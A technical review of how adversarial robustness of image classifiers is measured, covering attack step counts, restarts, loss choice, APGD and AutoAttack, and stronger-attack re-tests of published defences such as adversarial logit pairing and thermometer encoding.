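Starting from a pretrained model may also make one-step training safer. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained image model on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. FGSM training was stable at budgets below 24/255 when it updated only the network's bias terms, and below 16/255 when it updated small added modules. A different network, trained from scratch on the same images, collapsed at 8/255. Fine-tuning so few weights may limit how curved the loss can become, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

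### What short tests report about a collapsed model

A model with no robustness can appear almost perfectly robust if the test attack uses no more steps than the training attack. The collapsed models of Kim and colleagues did very well against a one-step attack but scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. Testing with adversarial images made on a separate network didn't reveal the failure either, since the models classified 80.8% of them correctly, only slightly fewer than the robust models.

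The same mistake can affect the choice of checkpoint. In the run Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, someone who chose the weights with the best FGSM accuracy would have kept the collapsed network instead of the robust one.

Seven steps of 2/255 were enough to reveal the collapse in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The size of the steps matters as well as their number. In the example with the loss c·t·(8 − t), an attack with steps of 8 goes from 0 to 8, where the slope points back, and then returns to 0. More steps would only repeat this cycle and never reach the peak at 4, which an attack with steps of 2 reaches on its second step.

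Some failures are less abrupt. Huang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 with Kim and colleagues' method, and it scored 9.79% against ten attack steps, 4.80% against 50 and 1.09% under AutoAttack. More steps don't always lower accuracy much, though, even when AutoAttack does. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that FGSM-PGK, a recent one-step method, had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 56.14% against ten steps of PGD and 55.36% against 50, but 48.94% under AutoAttack.

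## Experiments that vary the number of test attack steps

A test with too few attack steps can make a collapsed model look robust. Researchers measure how much the number of steps matters for other models by keeping the weights fixed, attacking the same images with more and more steps, and recording how far accuracy falls. Each result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lowest one is the closest to it.

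### The first measurements

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under one-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Part of the drop from seven steps to 20 probably occurs because seven steps of 2/255 are too few to cross the box of allowed perturbations from one side to the other, while 20 are enough. Mądry and colleagues tried other settings and found no significant further decrease.

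Later tests gave similar results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a published CIFAR-10 network from the same group with five runs of 100 steps. The attack reduced its accuracy to 44.83%, about one point below the 20-step result. The two networks may not be identical, because their clean accuracies differ slightly (87.14% and 87.3%).

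On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues varied both the number of steps and the number of runs, each from a new random start:

| Steps per run | One run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Increasing the number of attack steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with one run and by 1.1 points with 20 runs. Increasing the number of runs from one to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points at 40 steps and by 2.5 points at 100. Restarts had the larger effect but took 20 times the computation, compared with 2.5 times for the extra steps.

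### Curves that level off and curves that keep falling

Xie and Yuille measured accuracy on ImageNet over a much wider range of attack steps, from 10 to 2,000. Their networks all had the same 152-layer design and were trained against 30 attack steps. Accuracy levelled off for the network trained only on adversarial images, and was 39.2% at 2,000 steps. It was still falling at 2,000 steps for the networks trained on both clean and adversarial images, with or without logit pairing.

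Those mixed networks scored 20.9% and 23.0% at 2,000 steps, but the test stopped there, so their true robust accuracy could be much lower.

Giving clean and adversarial images separate batch normalisation layers made accuracy level off, with little change between 500 and 2,000 attack steps. Group normalisation had the same effect, with accuracy of 39.5% at 500 steps and 39.0% at 2,000. Mixed training therefore doesn't always produce a falling accuracy curve.

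Tests with few attack steps can also rank models wrongly. Xie and Yuille varied the settings of logit pairing and tested eight networks with both 10 and 2,000 steps. The network with the highest accuracy at 10 steps fell from 50.2% to 0.8% at 2,000, slightly below the network with the lowest accuracy at 10 steps, which fell from 38.1% to 2.1%.

Ten steps were too few for this test partly because they covered too little distance. The box was 32/255 wide and the default test step was 1/255, so ten steps left more than two-thirds of pixel values short of the edge they were moving toward. After 32 steps, every pixel value could have crossed the box, so distance can't explain why the accuracy of the mixed networks was still falling after hundreds of steps.

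### More steps or more starting points

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) found that steps and restarts had very different effects. They adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 against ten attack steps. Its robust accuracy was 57.4% against 20 steps and 57.2% against 100. These two results suggest that increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 made little difference.

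Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then attacked the network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. This test covered only 1,000 images, so the result has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The choice of images may explain some of the 4.3-point difference, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

Adding steps continues a search that may already have settled, while a restart begins a new search in another part of the box of allowed perturbations. Croce and Hein note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2020) that restarts are especially useful against models trained for robustness because they explore more of the input space. If only one random start in a thousand led to an adversarial example for some image, five runs would have about a 0.5% chance of finding it, and 1,000 runs would have about a 63% chance.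 Adding steps to a run that started in the wrong place might never find it.

This can be consistent with the experiment in which Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starts per image and found loss peaks of very similar height, because similar peaks can lie on both sides of the point where the model's answer changes. For an image close to that point, a slightly higher peak is enough to turn a correct answer into an error.

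A thousand restarts of 100 steps also takes a lot of computation. At 100,000 steps per image, testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take a billion passes, about as many as 200 epochs of training with 100 attack steps. Croce and Hein used a different loss to attack the same network with nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class. This took less than a hundredth of the steps per image and gave an accuracy of 54.94% on the full test set, which is not clearly different from Mosbach's 52.9%, given the sampling error in Mosbach's test.

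### Why the curve flattens

Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on twelve networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to be robust. For every network, half of the images that were eventually misclassified under attack were misclassified within two or three steps. The attack started at the original image and took steps of ε/4, so it could not reach the edge of the perturbation budget until the fourth step.

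Most of the remaining steps were spent on images for which the attack never succeeded. One of the twelve networks was a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, trained with extra unlabelled images. An attack of up to 1,000 steps per image, which stopped at its first success, took 6,214,308 steps in total on this network. About 99.8% of them were on images that the network still classified correctly at the end.

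On many of those images the attack had entered a cycle. Suppose the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the attack changes two pixel values from a start at (0, 0). The loss always rises with the first value. For the second value, it rises up to 3 and falls beyond that. The attack visits these points:

| Step | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
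| 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 |

The first value stops at the edge of the budget, because projection undoes every further increase. The second value jumps back and forth across 3, because steps of 2 from an even number never land on 3. Step 6 returns to the point from step 4, so further steps only alternate between the same two points.

With these settings, the attack can change each value in an image by only nine amounts, from −8 to 8 in steps of 2, ignoring the limits of the pixel range. The number of possible perturbations is enormous but finite, and each one determines the next, so every run must eventually repeat itself. This can take many steps because all 3,072 values must return to an earlier combination at once. The attack on the Carmon network began alternating between two perturbations after 845 steps on one image and entered a loop of four after 934 steps on another.

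Doldo and colleagues found cycles only on the boundary of the box. They suggest that the attack is often moving toward a peak in the loss outside the budget. Cycles of four or more perturbations were much more common on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet.

### What cycle detection saves

To detect a cycle, the program has to check whether a perturbation has occurred before. Storing every perturbation would take a lot of memory, so Doldo and colleagues use fixed random weights to combine each perturbation's entries into a single number, then store a short code for that number. If the code appears again, the attack on that image ends. Two different perturbations could share a code and end an attack too early, but robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection on all twelve networks.

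The table shows seven of the twelve networks. The savings are relative to a 1,000-step attack that already stops when it succeeds.

| Network | Mean steps, fooled images | Mean steps, other images | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 3.6 | 91 | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-ConvStem | 3.7 | 583 | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 4.8 | 542 | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 3.2 | 35 | 96.4% |
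| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 3.0 | 37 | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 8.0 | 983 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 7.5 | 983 | 1.7% |

In most cases, running time fell by nearly as much as the number of steps. The saving is smaller when the step limit is lower, because fewer attacks start repeating before they reach it, but with a limit of 100 steps the saving was still 20% to 60% on several networks.

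On the last two networks in the table, attacks on most of the surviving images ran for all 1,000 steps without repeating a perturbation. Attacks on the other two CIFAR-100 networks usually cycled within a few dozen steps. The last two networks come from the same earlier paper, and something in how they were built probably matters, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

Cycles can't be the only reason that curves flatten, because accuracy also barely changed on those two networks. When Doldo and colleagues doubled the step limit from 500 to 1,000 on their seven CIFAR networks, the attack fooled nine more images out of 10,000 on Improving_edm, eight more on Improving_trades, one more on the Carmon network and none on the other four.

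### Why a plateau can be too high

An attack run that enters a cycle will never succeed on that image, but a run with a different starting point, step size or loss might still find an adversarial example. Once every remaining run has entered a cycle, the curve stays flat however many steps are added, even if it is far from the true robust accuracy.

The step size can change the measured accuracy by several points. Croce and Hein attacked a network made with free adversarial training, using five runs of 100 steps at each of three step sizes. Its accuracy was 44.45% with steps of ε/10, 45.60% with steps of ε/4 and 48.83% with steps of 2ε. A step of 2ε moves each pixel value to an edge of its allowed range, so the attack tests only the corners of the perturbation box. On a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, the three results were within 0.2 points of each other, so step size matters more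 for some models than for others.

The loss function can matter far more. The usual loss is cross-entropy, or −ln p for the correct label. A network computes its probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on from raw class scores, or logits, z₁, z₂ and so on. If y is the correct class, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

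When the network is extremely confident in the correct answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. If the logits are 10, 8 and 4 and the first class is correct, its probability is about 0.88 and the attack gets a usable gradient. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change the network's decision on any image, but it makes the other probabilities so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack's steps don't change the image.

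Tests that vary only the number and size of attack steps can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes with and without momentum. Every version left accuracy at 78.94%. With a loss based on the gap between logits, ordinary PGD with steps of ε/4 lowered it to 40.28%.

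Croce and Hein propose a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is positive only when the model is wrong. For logits of 10, 8 and 4, the loss is −2/6, or about −0.33, and multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change it.

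### How APGD chooses its step size

AutoPGD, or APGD, is Croce and Hein's attempt to remove the step size from the tester's choices. It begins with steps of 2ε to explore the box, and makes them smaller when progress slows. With step size η, one update is

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^k)\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

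The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three-quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

At fixed points in the run, the algorithm decides whether to halve η. In a 100-step attack, these checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
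- The last check left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. In the two-value example above, an attack with steps of 2 could never reach 3, but after one halving it could reach 3 from either 2 or 4.

The timing of APGD's checks depends on the total number of steps. A 1,000-step run makes its first check after step 220, so its first 100 steps differ from those of a 100-step run. The loss often rises more slowly at first in longer runs. Plotting a curve for APGD therefore requires a separate run for each number of steps.

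Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images. They ran PGD with seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. PGD's loss generally plateaued early, except with extremely small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every number of steps they tried, from 25 to 1,000.

Croce and Hein also ran a broader comparison on 43 networks, giving each attack five runs of 100 steps. With cross-entropy, APGD did better than all six versions of PGD on 32 networks. Most of the networks where APGD did worse had misleading gradients, and PGD with steps of 2ε was the strongest version on those. They suggest that with such large steps PGD acts more like a random search, which depends less on good gradients.

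APGD was only modestly stronger than PGD on average. With cross-entropy loss, the best fixed version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD left 54.00%. Changing APGD's loss to DLR lowered the average further, to 48.53%. Nine of the 43 networks account for practically all of that drop, so the choice of loss matters much less for most models than the averages suggest.

### The disagreement over APGD

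Doldo and colleagues report the opposite result, that PGD is often stronger than APGD. They compared the two attacks on seven CIFAR networks at 500 steps per image, and five of the networks were more accurate under APGD than under PGD. For four of those five, the difference was between 7 and 11.5 points.

Both groups tested the Carmon network. They report the same clean accuracy, 89.69%, and both used a budget of 8/255.

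| Attack on the Carmon network | Source | Steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of ε/4 | Doldo and colleagues | 500 | 62.02% |
| PGD, steps of ε/4 | Doldo and colleagues | 1,000 | 62.01% |
| PGD, steps of ε/4 | Croce and Hein | 5 × 100 | 61.86% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Doldo and colleagues | 500 | 69.35% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Croce and Hein | 5 × 100 | 61.47% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | Croce and Hein | up to 5,000 queries | 66.63% |
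| APGD, DLR aimed at each wrong class | Croce and Hein | 9 × 100 | 59.54% |
| AutoAttack | Croce and Hein | four attacks combined | 59.53% |

The PGD results agree to within 0.2 points, so only the APGD results conflict. Doldo and colleagues used the APGD implementation that comes with AutoAttack, yet their result is almost eight points higher than that of APGD's inventors. It is even higher than the result for Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. Against an adversarially trained network, a gradient-based attack should normally be stronger than Square Attack.

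A fault or an unnoticed difference in Doldo and colleagues' APGD runs therefore seems more likely than a real weakness in the method, though only the Carmon network allows this direct check. If the same problem affected all four networks with large gaps, the comparison would rest on the other three, where the results are close. APGD is ahead by 0.47 and 1.23 points on two of them and behind by 0.22 on the third.

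Doldo and colleagues also object that the original comparison was unfair to PGD, because its runs had a fixed length of 100 steps and some probably spent many of those steps in cycles. A better baseline would jump to a new random start as soon as it detected a cycle. The objection is reasonable, but when they tested this baseline with a total of 500 steps, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single run. On the Carmon network, accuracy was 61.92%, still slightly above the 61.47% from Croce and Hein's APGD test.

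Their practical advice is to run PGD with cycle detection first, since it quickly finds most of the images that are easy to attack, and then run slower attacks only on the rest. This advice doesn't depend on who is right about APGD. On ImageNet, PGD alone came within one point of RobustBench's combined attacks for all but one of the five networks. The gap was up to three points on CIFAR-10 and up to seven on CIFAR-100.

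### How to read a curve of accuracy against steps

When the attack has few steps, measured accuracy mostly depends on how far the attack can move the input. Until the step sizes add up to 2ε, accuracy may fall with more steps because the attack can move the input further, rather than because it searches better. Comparisons between models are unreliable in this range, as the ten-step results of Xie and Yuille show.

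If the step size is fixed, a tester can get the whole curve of accuracy against step count from one long run by recording the step at which each image first fools the model. Durgule did this for 3,000 correctly classified images per network on Fashion-MNIST. Most images fooled the ordinary network at the first step. On a network trained with a budget of 0.1, the first errors were spread over many steps, which the final accuracy alone would not show.

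Durgule also warns against judging robustness from the average loss, since two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. However, those accuracies were measured at twice the budget used for the loss curves. At the same budget, the accuracies were also similar, 72.98% and 75.26%, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the warning than it seems.

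Doubling the number of steps at the high end of the tested range shows whether the attack has run long enough. On the Carmon network, going from 500 steps to 1,000 caused only one more image in 10,000 to be misclassified, so another doubling would probably achieve little. If a doubling still lowers accuracy by several percentage points, the final measured accuracy depends on where the tester stopped, and the attack should run for longer.

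Once accuracy stops falling as steps are added, the next test should change something other than the number of steps. On the Carmon network, doubling the steps lowered accuracy by 0.01 points, while changing the loss and targeting each wrong class lowered it by about 2.5 points. Other useful changes include smaller and larger step sizes, new random starts, a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and an attack that uses no gradients. If accuracy hardly moves under any of these changes, the plateau is more credible, although all of the attacks could still miss some adversarial examples.

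A gradient-free attack that lowers accuracy more than PGD is a strong warning sign, because it uses less information. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy had stopped lowering accuracy at 78.94%, but Square Attack lowered it to 47.99%.

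## Published defences re-tested with stronger attacks

Researchers have used stronger attacks to re-test many defences published by other groups, and some of the reported accuracies turned out to be far too high. A re-test can show that the original test of one defence was misleading, but not how often short tests mislead, because researchers tend to re-test defences they find important or suspicious. Most re-tests also change the loss, the step size or the number of restarts along with the number of steps, so isolating the effect of the extra steps takes some work.

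### The claim for adversarial logit pairing

The best-documented case began in March 2018, when Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed an addition to adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that a photograph of a cat and its altered copy both show cats, but not that they show the same cat. Logit pairing adds a penalty when the network gives the two images different logits. For a batch of m images, training minimizes

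$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\left(z(x_i),\, z(x_i')\right)$$

Here J is the usual loss on clean and adversarial images, z(x) is the list of logits for an image x, x′ is the adversarial copy of x, d measures how far apart z(x) and z(x′) are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack. The same training without the pairing penalty reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. Kannan and colleagues ran eight targeted attacks and reported the lowest accuracy. Some of these attacks took a single step, and the others took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Ten steps of that size move a pixel value by 20/255, but the allowed range is 32/255 wide, so from a random start three-eighths of the pixel values could not reach the edge they were moving toward.

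Kannan and colleagues noted that they had no proof the true robustness was close to the measured robustness, and that later attacks might succeed.

### Re-testing logit pairing with more steps

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first raised the number of steps in the released test code from the default of 20 to 100, changing nothing else, and accuracy fell significantly. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 98.6% of the images. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%.

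An ordinary network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget, though the attack needed fewer steps to succeed on it than on the logit-pairing network. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, which would slow an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released. The 27.9% and the 0.6% were therefore measured on different networks.

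Xie and Yuille largely answered that objection by training a new network with the settings in the original paper. As described earlier, its accuracy fell from 38.1% against ten steps to 2.1% against 2,000. Both tests used the same loss, budget and kind of random start, so the 36-point difference comes from the number of steps alone. Kannan and colleagues had reported 30.2% for a network of the same design against their eight attacks.

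Their later networks, which trained against 30 attack steps, kept much more robustness, so the pairing penalty may not have been the main problem.

### Longer runs and restarts

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested the same family of defences on smaller images and reported the effect of restarts separately. It also tested two other methods proposed by Kannan and colleagues, which take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits.

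The short attack in the table below is a common default, with 40 steps of size 2.55/255 on MNIST and ten of size 2/255 on the other datasets. The long attack takes 200 steps of size 50/255 on MNIST and 400 of size 4/255 on the others. The last column shows results for the long attack repeated from 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 100 on the others. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the attacks on it are targeted.

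| Dataset and defence | Short attack | Long attack | Long attack, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
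| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, most of the drop in accuracy came with the longer run. On MNIST, restarts lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing by 34.0 points, slightly more than the 31.6 points from the longer run. The longer runs also used larger steps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the number of steps. Restarts might have accounted for more of the drop if Mosbach and colleagues had added them to the short attack before lengthening it.

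They also recorded the loss from 10,000 random starts on single MNIST images. For some images, only a few starts led to a loss above 2.3. A loss that high means the correct digit has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine digits must have a higher one. Those images would probably have counted as robust in a test with only a handful of restarts.

On Tiny ImageNet, the logit-pairing network that Kannan and colleagues had released scored 6.3 points higher than the adversarially trained one under the short attack but 12.7 points lower under the strongest. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial logit pairing scored higher than adversarial training under every attack. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the method may add some robustness, but they couldn't rule out that it only distorts the loss surface.

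### MART and the effect of the loss

The drop for MART is smaller but still large enough to change a ranking. MART is a variant of adversarial training whose loss treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. Gowal and colleagues used it to train a large CIFAR-10 network with extra unlabelled images. The network's accuracy was 71.08% against 20 steps of PGD and 60.63% against their final set of attacks.

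That set differs from the 20-step test in its losses, restarts and number of steps, and Gowal and colleagues did not report how much each change contributed. Other evidence suggests that the loss matters more than the number of steps. In the 2026 comparison of MART with TRADES described earlier, MART kept its lead against 100 steps of the same attack and lost it only under AutoAttack.

Gowal and colleagues call this network an extreme case, but they saw milder versions of the same problem when they changed the loss that the training attack maximizes. With cross-entropy, a network's accuracy fell from 53.87% against 40 steps of PGD to 50.80% against the full set of attacks. With the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, it fell from 54.72% to 48.79%, so the 40-step test ranked the less robust network higher.

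Croce and Hein provide a clearer separation because they list each attack's results on 49 published networks. A 100-step attack with the usual cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy below the published figure on only 21 of them. Attacks with their DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, did so on 45. These attacks also took 100 steps per run, but they were run nine times on each network, each time targeting a different wrong class.

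The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks. The AutoAttack column counts an image as misclassified if any attack in the set fooled the network.

| Network | Published | Cross-entropy, 100 steps | DLR, 9 × 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.28% |
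| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |

On the last two networks, a 100-step attack with cross-entropy left accuracy higher than the original papers reported. Changing the loss and using nine targets then lowered their accuracies by 40 and 34 points. On the network by Mustafa and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack alone removed most of the reported robustness, but its settings differed from those of the original test in more than the number of steps.

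Wang and Zhang also reported the finding, cited earlier, that some CIFAR models are about as robust after training with fewer, larger attack steps. If that finding is based on the same networks and their original tests, it needs rechecking.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Misleading gradients, or gradient masking, can make extra attack steps useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause it:

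- The defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or one that causes numerical errors.
- The defence makes random choices, so each gradient is correct for only one draw.
- The defence runs many rounds of computation, through which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

They also list five warning signs, which may not catch every case:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
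- Attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with it.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Some of the original tests already showed such signs. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues attacked the logit-squeezing network with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. SPSA reduced accuracy to 54.1%, while the default PGD attack reduced it only to 70.6%, even though PGD computes the gradients directly.

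A defence by Verma and Swami still had nearly 40% accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no ten-class classifier should do better than about 10% on a balanced test set. Verma and Swami took the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have dropped much further.

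### Defences that more steps did not expose

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof of it. This meant their selection depended less on which defences already looked suspect than it does in most re-tests. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Using attacks of 100 to 10,000 steps, they broke six of those completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the other two, and the robustness claimed for it held up.

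Most of these results required a new way to compute gradients as well as enough steps. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.68 gives the same row. The encoding's derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a thousand steps of ordinary PGD would make no progress.

Buckman and colleagues designed a special attack for these codes, and a network trained against seven steps of it scored 80%. Athalye and colleagues lowered accuracy to 30% by using the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass. In their tests, a network adversarially trained without the encoding scored 47%. The original paper also contained a warning sign, because adversarial images made on another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access lowered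 it only to 80%.

Two years later, almost every new defence came with some attempt at an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they chose from recent conferences. They chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general.

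One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly. The original tests used 20 to 40 attack steps. Tramèr and colleagues tried 400, but the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image before every step. With 100 such steps, accuracy fell to 0.16% on an adversarially trained network for which the original paper had claimed 50.0%. This attack took a quarter as many steps as the failed one but needed two million gradients per image.

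Adding attack steps also failed against a classifier by Li and colleagues that combines three networks and four scoring terms. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms did much to distinguish between classes. A standard PGD attack on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The defence by Verma and Swami combines several networks that each predict one digit of a code for the class. Its published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57%. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested it with only 100 attack steps in every run. Accuracy dropped below 20% when they removed some numerically unstable operations and changed the loss. It dropped below 5% when they also aimed at each wrong class in turn, restarted the attack five times and counted it as successful if any point along its path fooled the model.

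In another of the thirteen cases, Tramèr and colleagues did suspect that the attack was too short. Pang and colleagues had tested a set of deliberately diverse networks with ten steps of ε/10. Oddly, attacks that started at the original image succeeded more often than attacks from a random start. This could be because ten steps of ε/10 are just enough to reach any edge of the box from its centre, but from a random start half of the pixel values begin too far away to reach the edge they are moving toward.

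### Advice for testers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and colleagues, includes a checklist based on this kind of experience. One item is to investigate attack settings carefully. For the number of steps, this means raising it until accuracy stops falling and reporting the curve of accuracy against steps, so readers can see whether it has levelled off. Other items include using several different kinds of attack, reporting results at a range of budgets, and testing with attacks that the network did not train on.

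A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), for example, worked through the list. Its tests included 20 and 100 steps of a PGD-style attack, a Carlini–Wagner attack, adversarial images made on another network, and random search.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on the checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the advice sometimes overestimated robustness. They blamed the need to tune an attack for every new defence, and built AutoAttack to avoid that tuning.

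### What AutoAttack and RobustBench fix

AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings on every network:

| Attack | Runs | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 1 | 100 steps |
| APGD, DLR loss, targeted | 9, one per wrong class | 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | 9, one per wrong class | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

That makes up to 1,900 attack steps per image, plus the queries, which need only forward passes. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

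Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, it was 0.03 points higher than reported. That network's creators had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

Thirteen out of 49 is the closest figure here to a rate of serious overestimation, but it doesn't measure how often tests with few attack steps overestimate robustness. This is because the original tests also differed from AutoAttack in their losses and restarts, and Croce and Hein could include only defences whose networks or code they could get.

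RobustBench fixes the perturbation budget as well as these attacks. It limits the change to each pixel value to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Another CIFAR-10 list limits the perturbation's overall length instead.

### The dispute over a fixed test

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Results on the k-Winners-Take-All defence support this argument. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence to 18.50%, and an attack designed for the defence reduced it to 0.16%, though the two groups may have tested different copies of the network.

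Defences with random components also make it hard to use the same test settings for every defence. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, left out FAB and changed Square Attack's rule for accepting a move.

Athalye and colleagues say that limiting an attacker's computation, for example to fewer than several thousand steps, has no meaning for security. A defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the network more robust. In the timing experiments described earlier, Liang and colleagues also found that AutoAttack's step limit often ended a search before it had found its best value.

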